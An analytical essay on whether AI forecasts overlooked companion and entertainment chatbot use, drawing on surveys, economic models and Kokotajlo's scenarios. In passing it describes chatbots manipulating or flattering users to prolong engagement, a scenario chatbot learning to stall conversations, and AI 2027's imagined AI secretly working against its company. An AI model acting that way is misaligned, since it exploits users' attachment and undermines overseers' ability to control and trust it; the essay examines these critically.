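# Did AI forecasters overlook entertainment and companionship?

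## The question and how it can be tested

AI forecasters predict what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and with what consequences. They include economists, AI researchers who answer surveys, and writers who set out detailed scenarios of the coming years. Most of their forecasts are about work, such as which tasks a machine can perform, when it will match a paid professional, and how much output will grow as a result. Meanwhile, many people have used AI to pass the time, play games, or talk to something that seems to care about them. A critic could therefore say that forecasters prepared for AI that works and overlooked how many people also wanted it for companionship or entertainment.

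As it stands the accusation is too loose to check. "Overlooked" could mean several things, and so could "companionship".

### Products and uses

A companion chatbot is a chatbot built mainly for an ongoing social, romantic or role-play relationship with an AI character. The standard example is Replika, an app in which users name an avatar and choose whether it is a friend or a partner. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a chatbot that a company sells for any purpose. Companion use means using any chatbot, including a general assistant, for company, emotional support or a simulated relationship. Entertainment use means using AI for fun or to pass the time, including playing games, role-playing, and making pictures or videos.

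A parasocial relationship is a bond that a person feels with a figure who does not return it in the ordinary human way. The University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025) traces the idea to 1956, when the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described television viewers who felt they knew the people on the screen. The Cambridge Dictionary's definition now covers bonds with an artificial intelligence as well as with celebrities and fictional characters. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because they respond to the user, though not as a friend would. A television presenter never hears the viewer, whereas a chatbot replies to what the user types and may store it for later conversations.

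### A short history

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, which many people call the first chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. Its best-known script turned a user's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum wanted a platform for research on conversation between people and machines and did not intend to invent a chatbot. Users confided in it anyway. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could continue in private, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The journalist Kelli María Korducki quotes his 1976 remark that short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Microsoft later designed a chatbot for this kind of attachment, XiaoIce, and launched it in China in May 2014. *From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) describes it as the first widely deployed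 social chatbot, meaning one that serves a need for affection and belonging. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, reported more than 660 million users in five countries, although they counted every subscriber as active. Replika followed in November 2017 and had 2 million users within about two months.

Games and companions built on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, reached consumers before ChatGPT, the general assistant that made chatbots famous. Nick Walton, who worked in a laboratory at Brigham Young University, released AI Dungeon in May 2019. It used OpenAI's GPT-2 to generate a text adventure in response to the player's choices. A fuller version that December, which let players type any action they liked, drew 100,000 people in a week, and the total reached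 1.5 million by June 2020. Character.AI, whose two founders had developed Google's LaMDA chatbot, opened to the public on September 16, 2022, with characters that users write and publish for one another. ChatGPT followed on November 30. It had 100 million monthly users after two months and 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Anyone who wrote a forecast after 2018 could also have read about XiaoIce in Microsoft's paper.

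### Why the line between products blurs

People do not use chatbots only in the ways they are marketed. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and then interviewed 15 from each group. Survey participants ranked sixteen roles that the chatbot might play for them. ChatGPT users ranked "assistant" highest and Replika users ranked "friend" highest, as the products' marketing would suggest. But "advisor" ranked near the top in both groups, and Replika users gave "assistant" the same average rank as "partner".

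The interviews showed overlap in both directions. About half of the Replika users also used it for practical tasks, such as help with writing or with a foreign language. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. About a third of the ChatGPT users confided in it. A 23-year-old who had moved to a new city and felt isolated talked to it as he would to a counsellor. A father who began with medical questions about his son's chronic illness came to rely on it for emotional support. The interviewees were heavy users, and the researchers found some of them in online groups devoted to the two chatbots, so these fractions cannot be applied to the wider public.

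Companion use is hard to count because people also turn to general chatbots for company and use companion apps for other things. Replika had somewhat more than 40 million users in 2025, if you include people who signed up and left. Suppose, for illustration, that one in twenty of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users sometimes turned to it for company. That would be 45 million people, about as many as Replika's total, and a tally of companion apps would miss all of them. The same tally would count the use of Replika for writing help as companionship.

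Lawmakers have also had to decide what counts as a companion chatbot. According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the state's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, applies to systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and of sustaining a relationship over many conversations. This definition is broad, because any fluent general assistant has a fair amount of that capability. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims lists exemptions for customer-service bots and stand-alone voice devices, and advises that outside these exemptions a chatbot's purpose does not determine whether the law covers it. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions that can act on their own initiative, defines companions by purpose instead, because companions and assistants increasingly run on the same software. For judging forecasts, it seems best to classify products by their purpose,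 but to count people according to what they use a product for.

### Omission, mis-sizing and mis-weighting

The charge against forecasters contains three claims, and a forecast can be innocent of one and guilty of another.

Omission means leaving a use out of a forecast altogether, and checking for it mostly requires reading the forecasts. If a forecast sets out to describe life with AI in general but never mentions friendship, romance or play, the claim is confirmed for that forecast. A single dated passage about AI friends refutes it. The narrative scenarios that forecasters published in 2021 and 2025 are an obvious place to look. An economist who estimates how many accounting tasks a model can do can't be faulted for omitting companionship, because the estimate was never about how people spend their free time. Mentioning AI companions also shows less foresight in a 2024 forecast than it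 would have in 2012, because by 2024 they were already in the news.

A forecast can fairly be said to have overlooked companionship if all its numbers and conclusions would stand even if nobody ever used a chatbot for company. A defender may reply that companionship was implicit, because anyone who predicted fluent conversation had in effect predicted that people would enjoy it, and saw no need to say so. That has some merit, but nearly any use of AI is implicit in some capability, so accepting this defence would make omission almost impossible to prove.

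Forecasters mis-sized a use if they predicted it but got its scale or date wrong. Testing this claim requires a forecast with a number, or at least a year, and a later measurement in the same unit. Most comparisons will go wrong because the units differ. XiaoIce's 660 million are subscribers, Replika's 40 million are people who ever signed up, and ChatGPT's 900 million are people who use it in a given week. None of these figures can be used to test a forecast about the share of adults with an AI friend, which requires a survey of a representative sample that included roughly that question. A forecast in hours requires a record of time spent, and one in dollars requires revenue figures. The claim holds if the measured figure falls well outside the forecaster's range, whether the forecast was too high or too low. A vague forecast such as "many people will befriend AIs" can't be tested this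 way because it is compatible with almost any outcome.

Mis-weighting, the hardest of the three to test, occurs when a forecaster gets the scale of a use roughly right but misjudges how much it matters. Someone might correctly expect companion use to stay a minor part of what people do with chatbots, and conclude that a forecast of AI's risks can ignore it. Confirming mis-weighting requires showing that companion use changes people enough to alter the forecast's conclusions. Experiments that assign people to different kinds of chatbot use could provide evidence, as could studies that follow users over months. The claim fails if such studies find small effects, or effects no larger than those of asking an assistant for advice. It also fails if the forecaster gave the use its due weight and readers overlooked that part of the forecast.

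### Adoption and influence

Omission and mis-sizing are mainly about adoption, meaning who starts using AI, for what, and why. Mis-weighting is about influence, meaning how AI affects the people who use it. Testing for influence requires different evidence. Surveys, message logs and download counts measure adoption, but even large amounts of this data can't show whether anyone's beliefs or friendships changed.

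The two can come far apart. Counts of ChatGPT messages put companionship at a small share of the total, and it is tempting to stop there. But a share of messages treats every message alike. Let *s* be the share of all AI use that is companion use, and let *k* be the influence of an hour of companion use relative to an hour of any other use. Companion use then accounts for this share of total influence:

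*ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*)

If *s* is 5% and *k* is 1, the answer is 5%. If *k* is 10, it is about 34%, and if *k* is 19, one-twentieth of the use has half of the influence. The formula shows that the argument depends on *k*, but it proves nothing about the real world because nobody has measured *k*.

One reason *k* might be well above 1 is that companion talk has no natural end, unlike a request for a spreadsheet formula, which ends when the formula works. Some developers have also set out to prolong it. Zhou and colleagues optimised XiaoIce for the expected number of conversational turns per session and reported an average of 23. They noted that skills for completing tasks often lower that number in the short term, because users get what they came for sooner, but they kept those skills to strengthen the emotional bond in the long run.

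Trust is another reason. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika and ChatGPT users rated their chatbots about equally on cognitive trust, which rests on performance (4.56 and 4.49). On affective trust, which rests on the relationship and includes a willingness to admit one's worst mistakes, Replika scored 5.74 and ChatGPT 4.03. People may well be more influenced by something they trust in this way. The comparison cannot show that Replika produced the trust, because its users were also more inclined to see minds in machines generally, and may have been so before they started using it.

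It is also uncertain whether *k* exceeds 1. People ask general assistants about medicine, money and politics, and an answer that reads as neutral information may shift a belief more easily than a character's opinion would. Much entertainment use probably has no lasting effect. Someone who spends a weekend playing AI Dungeon has adopted AI but may be unchanged by it. Influence can also be welcome, as when a chatbot makes someone less lonely or more confident with other people.

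### Manipulation, dependence and value drift

Forecasts of harm tend to run several kinds of influence together, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Suppose a woman tells her companion chatbot that she has an early shift and must sleep, and it replies that it will be frightened without her. She stays another hour out of guilt, though she has learned nothing relevant to whether she should. *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark that sorts chatbot replies by how they treat a user's attachment, has one category for strategies that keep a user engaged beyond what the question needed and another for replies that present the chatbot as better than human company. Both are close to manipulation, but a reply can fit either category without being manipulative, as when a good follow-up question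 keeps someone talking.

Dependence is use that meets two conditions, both necessary. The person finds it hard to reduce, and it displaces other activities or relationships. A woman who talks to a chatbot every day on her commute but could easily stop is not dependent on it. A boy is dependent if he asks a chatbot every night whether his friends are angry with him, has tried and failed to stop, and now sees those friends less. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), an analysis of Reddit accounts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots, found this sort of reassurance seeking, along with social substitution and distress when a chatbot's memory or availability changed. Such accounts show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, since people with an untroubled habit have less reason to post.

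Value drift here means a lasting change, caused by using AI, in what a person cares about or endorses. For example, a man who has always wanted his friends to tell him when he is wrong might spend a year with a chatbot prone to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. By the end, he sees disagreement as a kind of disloyalty and, on reflection, endorses this new view. He may not feel compelled to use the chatbot, and no one may have tricked him. Value drift is therefore easy to miss in any study that asks people whether they are satisfied.

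Real cases are usually harder to classify. One of the Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed, a divorced 43-year-old man raising a child, told them, "I stopped looking for human dates as soon as I met Alice" (a pseudonym for his chatbot). Alice displaced a relationship he might have had, but he did not describe trying to cut down. He may have come to value human partnership less. Or his values may not have changed, because he already believed that romance was no longer realistic for him and Alice was the best option left. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a record of what he wanted before he installed the app.

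## Definitions, economic models and task lists

Forecasters of advanced AI have to define it first, and most of the standard definitions are about jobs. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a chatbot that millions of people loved would count only to the extent that it did something they would otherwise pay a person to do. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published new principles in 2026 that put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

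Surveys of experts have used similar wording. In 1972, Michie polled the audience of a lecture series at University College London, and most expected something like human-level machine intelligence to take at least fifty years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked researchers about "high-level machine intelligence". Their questionnaire, which appears in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), defined this as a machine that can carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues began a series of larger surveys in 2016. They consulted all the earlier surveys and based their definition on one of them, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The emphasis on work may have passed from survey to survey in this way.

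In the largest round, held in 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked most of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both instructions make sense for predicting when a technical capability will arrive, but they draw attention away from companionship. Many people would say that part of the point of a friend is that the friend is human, so a respondent could reasonably exclude friendship along with jury service. The second instruction also excludes the question of how many people will take up with a chatbot, since that is a matter of adoption.

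The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outdo every worker by 2047. That date is little help in predicting when people would start to befriend chatbots, which takes a far less capable machine. Character.AI had already been open for a year when the researchers gave their forecasts.

Some definitions are wider. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, uses one that covers "every or almost every task humans are able to do currently", which includes sitting up with a worried friend. "Transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The phrase doesn't refer to jobs, and a technology that changed friendship and marriage that much would qualify. But the industrial revolution is best known for changing production, and most people would first look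 for a change of that size in economic output.

### Milestones and concerns

Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do 39 specific tasks, from folding laundry to winning the World Series of Poker. Entertainment is well represented, but as games to play well or products to sell. Seven items are about playing games such as Go, StarCraft 2 and Angry Birds, two are about composing songs, and one is about writing fiction good enough for the New York Times best-seller list. The item closest to social skill is telephone banking, which the machine must handle "without annoying customers more than humans". No item covers keeping a lonely person company, holding someone's interest for months, or changing someone's mind.

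Age explains only part of this. Grace and colleagues kept 32 items from earlier rounds, which let them compare answers over time, and added seven in 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous. All seven are skilled work:

- wiring a house
- building a website that takes payments
- patching a security flaw
- fine-tuning a language model
- running a machine learning study and writing it up
- replicating such a study
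- solving a long-standing problem in mathematics

The survey was about AI in general and its designers were free to choose the milestones, so this list is a fair example of omission.

The questions about harm were broader. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a summary by the group that ran the survey, reports that 1,345 participants rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, and manipulation of large-scale public opinion ranked second, with 79%. Disruption of the labour market ranked lower, as The Decoder's *A survey of 2778 researchers* pointed out. So these researchers did consider harms beyond job losses, including manipulation, but the kind that worried them affects whole populations, as propaganda does. None of the five scenarios that drew most concern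 resembles a chatbot exploiting one user's fear of being alone.

Other forecasters did ask about relationships. In October 2023, Elon University polled US adults on how AI would affect their lives by 2040. Relationships with other people ranked fourth among their main concerns, after privacy, employment and politics, according to Imagining the Digital Future's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions*. The project also asked experts similar questions, but they were not a representative sample.

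### From tasks to output

Economists usually approach AI by breaking jobs into tasks. For the United States, the list of tasks normally comes from O\*NET, a database of occupations. According to *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025), researchers have used O\*NET to estimate how many jobs firms could move abroad, how many could be done from home and, more recently, how many AI will affect.

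Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, applied this approach to large language models. Their list had 19,265 tasks from 1,016 occupations, such as setting up a patient's ventilator or emailing a customer to confirm a shipment. Human raters and, separately, OpenAI's GPT-4 model judged whether AI could at least halve the time a person needs for the work with no loss of quality. In the paper's main measure, a task counted as fully exposed if a chatbot alone was enough, and as half exposed if someone would have to build extra software around the model. For example, a job with ten equally important tasks, two exposed to a chatbot alone and four that need extra software, has an exposure of 2 + (½ × 4) = 4 tasks out of 10, or 40%. On this measure, about 80% of US workers are in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% are in occupations with more than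 half exposed.

In their 2013 study, Frey and Osborne assessed whole occupations. According to Eloundou and colleagues, Frey and Osborne labelled some US occupations by how easily machines could take them over, then used a machine learning classifier to estimate this for the rest.

Neither list includes leisure. An hour a care worker spends talking to a widower can appear as a task because it is part of a job, but the same hour with his daughter can't. The exposure test also doesn't suit companionship, because it looks for time savings. Halving the time it takes to confirm a shipment is useful, but few people want to halve an evening with a friend. Researchers have since used the same database to classify requests to Claude and ChatGPT, so they measure even actual chatbot use by work tasks.

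Exposure is only a share of tasks. To forecast output, an economist also needs to know how much money AI saves on them. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, combines the two in a formula that *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique of the paper, restates in words: the gain in productivity is the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI affects, multiplied by the average cost saving. Productivity here is total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. In symbols,

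*g* ≈ *a* × *c*

where *g* is the productivity gain, *a* is the affected share of GDP and *c* is the average saving.

If a task makes up 2% of GDP and AI makes it a quarter cheaper, the economy can produce everything it did before with about 0.5% fewer resources. The formula adds up these savings across all the affected tasks. It is an approximation because large savings would lead firms and customers to change what they do.

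Suppose, for illustration, that a country's GDP is $30 trillion and that AI affects tasks worth $1.5 trillion of it. Then *a* is 5%. If AI makes those tasks 20% cheaper on average, *c* is 20% and the gain is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1% of GDP, which is $300 billion.

### An hour with a free companion

Suppose a woman in this country talks to a free companion chatbot for an hour every evening, an hour she used to spend alone. No money changed hands for that hour, so it was not part of GDP and adds nothing to *a*. Because the formula multiplies *a* by the saving, her hour adds nothing to the productivity gain, whatever the chatbot does for her. If ten million people did the same, they would spend 3.65 billion hours a year with their companions, and the formula would still give a productivity gain of zero.

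In practice the answer is only roughly zero, because subscriptions to companion apps count towards GDP. If a million people in the example paid $10 a month, they would add $120 million a year, or 0.0004% of GDP. A chatbot may also replace something people used to pay for, such as a visit from a carer, in which case the formula includes the saving. But measured output may fall if the woman cancels a $15 film subscription because she prefers talking to her chatbot for free, even though she is better off by her own account.

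GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves and one another without pay, so none of this is specific to AI or to Acemoglu. A forecaster could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred about how many people would use AI companions and hardly need to change the productivity forecast.

Acemoglu notes that some of the new tasks AI creates may have negative social value, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, and he discusses how to include them in an estimate of AI's effects. The same reasoning applies directly to AI companions. If a company pays engineers to make its chatbot harder to leave, their work adds to GDP, but a measure of welfare has to subtract the harm if users end up lonelier or poorer. A model with this correction can count some of what happens to people in their free time, but only as harm caused by paid work, so it still omits the value of a pleasant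 evening that cost nothing.

Much of the argument over Acemoglu's paper has also been about output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects in general but leaves out the most important ones. Its main example is research, where it argues that heavier use of computing could double productivity growth. That may be right, but a forecaster who accepted it would raise the estimate of *g* and still have no entry for companionship.

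### Social and creative skill

People have long assumed that machines take over routine work first, and work that depends on ideas or on dealing with people last. Eloundou and colleagues review research that supports this assumption, in which workers with routine and repetitive tasks ran the highest risk of losing them to technology. A forecaster who extended the pattern to chatbots would have expected AI companions to come late, if at all.

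The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed did not overlook creative work. In 2023 they gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work. They expected publishable mathematical theorems to take 22 years. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe imitating a hit artist as a "very economically valuable" task, alongside coding a payment site, so they had noticed that AI could entertain people. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth, with 39. Respondents seem to have been more inclined to think their own profession was safe.

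Social skill is a harder case. The raters in *GPTs are GPTs* tended to have trouble rating tasks where a rule or custom calls for human judgement or empathy, such as counselling. Their instructions help explain why, since they required AI to match the quality of the human's work, which meant that whoever received it "would not notice or care" that a model had helped. Many counselling clients would care a great deal. Counselling therefore looks resistant to AI by that standard, but it doesn't follow that companionship is too.

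The belief that social skill is hard to automate could be correct for nurses and negotiators and still mislead anyone who used it to forecast the use of companion chatbots. Replacing a professional takes much more skill than being better than no company, and people who use a companion chatbot would often otherwise be watching television or talking to nobody, and would not usually be seeing a counsellor. Someone alone at two in the morning may find a chatbot worth talking to even if a good friend would be far better. ELIZA's users confided in a program that mostly rephrased what they typed.

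It is hard to establish how many forecasters reasoned this way. Eloundou and colleagues did not, because they did not forecast adoption. They also warned that a list of tasks may leave out unstated skills that a job requires. Being good company is plausibly one of these skills for a barber or a nurse, for example.

### Tools built for output and wages

The best defence of the economic models is that they were designed to study paid work. A government that wants to know whether tax receipts will rise, or which workers may need retraining, has good reason to count paid tasks and ignore leisure. Eloundou and colleagues measured the technical capacity to make labour more efficient, and they stated that they were not predicting how quickly anyone would develop or adopt the technology. It is unfair to fault them for missing Replika, because companionship was outside the scope of their study.

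This defence seems right for Eloundou and colleagues and for Acemoglu's formula. If anyone erred, it was readers who mistook a forecast of productivity for a forecast of how much AI would matter. The defence is weaker for the definitions. OpenAI's charter has a wider purpose than modelling wages. It defines the technology that the company promises will benefit "all of humanity", and a machine can help or harm people who don't use it for work. The defence partly holds for the surveys. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence serves a narrow purpose, but Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad such machines would be for humanity in the long run, and answering that requires some idea of how people would live with them.

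### Willingness to accept

Economists can value things people use for free by measuring willingness to accept, the payment a person would require to give something up for a given period. A researcher might offer people increasing sums to go without online maps for a month and record the lowest sum each person accepts. The measure automatically includes leisure, because the sum reflects everything a person uses the maps for, whether deliveries or Sunday walks.

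In June and July 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of forecasters, applied the idea to chatbots by asking its members to predict the average willingness to accept among US adults who use them. The median expert and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an unusually good record) both predicted about $450 a month for 2026, or $5,400 a year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. These figures are predictions, not measurements of what users demand. If AI progresses rapidly, the panel expects the average to reach $1,500 a month in 2030.

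In 2019, researchers asked people similar questions about older services. Respondents valued a year of digital maps at $3,648, a year of email at $8,414 and a year of search engines at roughly $17,530. Chatbots appear to be worth more than maps and less than email, though the institute warns against comparing the figures directly, partly because it offered higher sums in its own survey, which would tend to push the average up.

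The $450 average is also a poor guide to what a typical user would want because, as panel members noted, a minority of heavy users with very high valuations dominate the mean. If 95 out of 100 users would give up their chatbot for $100 a month and the other five would want $7,100, the average would be (95 × $100 + 5 × $7,100) / 100 = $450.

Those five people matter for any forecast of dependence. One may run a business with the chatbot's help, and another may be unable to face a month without a companion. Willingness to accept counts both as value. A man who had tried and failed to cut down would probably demand a lot of money to stop, and the measure would count his difficulty as a benefit. It therefore corrects the formula's zero but doesn't show whether the hours were good for him. The $450 figure also doesn't separate companionship from help with spreadsheets, though the same panel has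 forecast AI companionship separately.

The panel also predicted life satisfaction, which comes closer to measuring whether people are better off. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the world average was 5.44 in 2025. For most groups of forecasters and most speeds of AI progress, the median prediction for 2040 was only about 5.5 to 5.6. Yet the median expert expected that if AI progressed rapidly, economic growth in advanced economies would reach 5% a year by 2050, more than double the recent rate.

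Many panel members justified a flat line simply by noting that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had hardly moved the average. Their forecast therefore doesn't imply that companion use will have no effect. If a pandemic barely changed the average, chatbots could make some people less lonely and others more isolated without visibly changing it.

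## Scenarios, risk essays and numerical forecasts

Scenarios that describe life with AI year by year should cover companionship, which economists who model paid work can reasonably leave out. Two well-known scenarios of this kind can be checked directly. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first alone in August 2021, fifteen months before ChatGPT came out, and led the team that published the second in April 2025. Other forecasters have made numerical predictions about AI companionship, which should be easier to score, but the wording of the questions often makes scoring difficult.

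### A scenario from 2021

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that took the first as given, and so on to 2026. This method forced him to decide what people would be doing with the technology each year. He admitted that he had to make a lot of it up.

In his account, the chatbots of 2022 are fun but erratic. Intellectuals think them shallow and they have few serious uses, but people pay for them because they enjoy them. Assistants that can shop for you or build you a website are mostly a hope at this stage and don't mature until 2026. So at least one forecaster expected people to want chatbots for fun years before they were much use at work.

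The market he described already existed. The day after he posted the essay, he added a note saying he had just learned that chatbots in China had 10 million active users and brought in $420 million a year. He later added a pointer to XiaoIce. He had worked out from the technology alone that people would pay to chat with a machine, but he had not looked at the products people were already using.

Other forecasters also seem to have overlooked entertainment and companionship. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the 2025 scenario, praised Kokotajlo's essay in *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, and recalled that when the essay appeared, "nobody except researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI". But Replika had passed 2 million users by early 2018. Alexander may have meant only large language models, but AI Dungeon ran on one, and 1.5 million people had played it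 by June 2020.

Kokotajlo had also read that the world chatbot market was worth about $2 billion in 2021 and would grow by about 30% a year, and his note predicted faster growth. At 30% the market would reach about $7.4 billion in 2026 ($2 billion × 1.3⁵). OpenAI's revenue alone was running at more than $2 billion a year by the end of 2023, so he was probably right if general assistants count. But that revenue comes from every kind of use, so it doesn't show how much people were paying for fun.

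In the scenario, the excitement is fading by 2024. Chatbots are still fun for some people, "but that userbase is mostly captured already", and growth has slowed. A stereotype has developed of the naive basement-dweller whose only friend is a chatbot he believes is conscious. Kokotajlo adds that the stereotype has some basis in reality. He seems to have pictured companion use as a slightly embarrassing niche that would fill up within a couple of years.

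In the same year of Kokotajlo's scenario, developers train a chatbot to keep conversations going for as long as possible, and it starts stalling. They notice, feel silly and change the training goal. Kokotajlo had seen one way a chatbot could learn to keep users talking, but he expected developers to treat it as a bug. Zhou and colleagues had already chosen longer conversations as the goal for XiaoIce.

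In his scenario for 2025, AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and then often betray one another. A million gamers go to a website to play against it, because many of them find "conversations with a point" more exciting than ordinary chatbots. In 2026, the same techniques lead to a personalised avatar that plays video games with you and is also your friend. It can talk intelligently about the game while playing, and every month you can download a version that knows more games and is better company.

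By then hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots. They mostly want practical help, such as advice on whether to wear shorts today, but most also have a few open-ended conversations for fun, and "many people start treating chatbots as friends". Assistants and entertainment chatbots are no longer distinct, because users like a chatbot that can do both. Manoli and colleagues found much the same overlap among their ChatGPT and Replika users.

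### How the scenario held up

Kokotajlo wrote in a comment after ChatGPT's release that he had been feeling "mildly bad" about having put chatbots at the centre of the story, until he saw how the public took to ChatGPT.

In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo looked back at his essay and said he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. He had written of hundreds of millions of regular users, and "it's already billions". Billions may be too high, but ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the true total was almost certainly above his range. He didn't mention his line about a captured user base, which has proved less accurate. ChatGPT's audience has grown several times over since early 2023, and Replika had more than 40 million sign-ups by 2025.

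His remark that many people treat chatbots as friends is too vague to mark for scale, though he deserves credit for including it.

He was wrong about the avatar that plays games. Since AI could already play video games, he had assumed that developers would simply add games to a chatbot's training. He hadn't considered how expensive it would be for a model to watch a game. A language model processes its input in small pieces called tokens, and video takes a great many of them. He also told Collier that announcing ChatGPT could play Minecraft with you wouldn't bring OpenAI much more revenue. He wished he had done "more napkin math about the business side".

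A rough calculation, using invented figures, might have gone like this. Suppose the model looks at two frames a second, each frame takes 300 tokens, and a million tokens cost $1. An hour of play then uses 2 × 300 × 3,600 = 2.16 million tokens and costs $2.16. Someone who plays for an hour every evening costs the company about $65 a month, so if she pays $20 for her subscription, the company loses $45. An hour of typed conversation might involve 10,000 tokens of new text, which would cost a penny at the same price. A gap of this size would explain why people got AI friends to talk to several years before they got AI friends to play with. Falling prices could close the gap, which would mean Kokotajlo was right about the demand even though he got the date wrong.

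Here Kokotajlo expected more AI entertainment than people got, whereas forecasters are usually accused of expecting too little. His Diplomacy forecast went wrong in a similar way. An AI called Cicero played the game well in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast, but it did not draw crowds who wanted to talk to it. Kokotajlo recalls that the researchers hid from the other players that Cicero was an AI, because they thought anyone who knew might talk it into giving up its resources.

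### Propaganda and friendship

Kokotajlo gave much more space to propaganda than to friendship. In his scenario for 2024, Russia and other governments use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns train models directly on persuasion, using polls to measure whether people who see a piece of content move towards the desired opinion. Chatbots also nudge their users' opinions, because developers reward them partly for bringing people round to "better views". By 2026 the internet has split into territories belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, and most people stay in one and adopt its opinions.

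Katja Grace, who led the surveys of AI researchers, told him that he had probably exaggerated one premise, that most of America got its news from sites such as Twitter and Reddit. She pointed out that many people over 40 still relied on television, radio and newspapers.

The split didn't happen. In 2025, Astral Codex Ten listed the predicted wave of propaganda among the essay's few errors, and Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". Kokotajlo and Collier disagreed about why. Collier thought that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and that developers have trouble giving a model a partisan slant because its outlook comes from its training texts. Kokotajlo replied that a competent propagandist would use a tilt too slight for outsiders to notice. A company training for this would first have to measure whether its chatbot had changed a user's mind, which he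 thought would be a substantial technical problem. He doubted that any company was doing it, since no whistleblower had come forward.

He still put "huge error bars" on the total effect of AI propaganda and would not rule out that it had been as large as he predicted, so that part of the forecast can't be checked. The visible part, that the internet would divide into separate ideological systems, was wrong.

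Collier also asked what experiments on a chatbot's answers could reveal hidden influence. Kokotajlo suggested looking instead at the effect on the user, as with something like ChatGPT's sycophancy, which can leave users "more addicted" even though no single sentence is responsible. He also passed on the opinion of someone at OpenAI that the product teams were in effect training ChatGPT to keep users and sell them better subscriptions. This is hearsay, and it concerns sales, not politics. But the influence it describes occurs within a long relationship between one person and one chatbot, and in 2021 Kokotajlo had treated such relationships as mostly harmless. The avatar in his scenario has no power over her friend. If experiments on persuasion and attachment show that such relationships change people, he gave them too little weight.

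In one passage of the essay, people's wish to be entertained does change what chatbots tell them, and then perhaps what people believe about machines. Users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. Chatbots that deny having any are boring, so developers drift towards ones that describe their pleasures and pains and complain that the system is rigged. Excerpts go viral, and more users ask the same questions in the hope of similar answers. Kokotajlo judged this partly right in 2026. Companies did begin with flat denials and some later moved away from them, but he thought he had probably put too much weight on market forces. Collier pointed out that Anthropic, for one, had acted out of conviction when it chose not to train Claude to deny having feelings.

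### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method to tell a darker story. An imaginary American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, Chinese spies steal one of its models, and by the autumn of 2027 its best AI is secretly working against it. The scenario covers leisure in only part of a paragraph. In July 2027 OpenBrain releases a cheap model, gamers enjoy conversations with lifelike characters, and 10% of Americans (about 34 million people), mostly young, consider an AI "a close friend".

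AI 2027 does mention AI companionship, but its story would hardly change without that passage. In October a whistleblower leaks evidence that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control. The public turns on the company, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The 34 million Americans who consider an AI a friend play no part in this backlash, although some of them would presumably feel strongly about a threat to shut their friends down, and politicians would hear about it.

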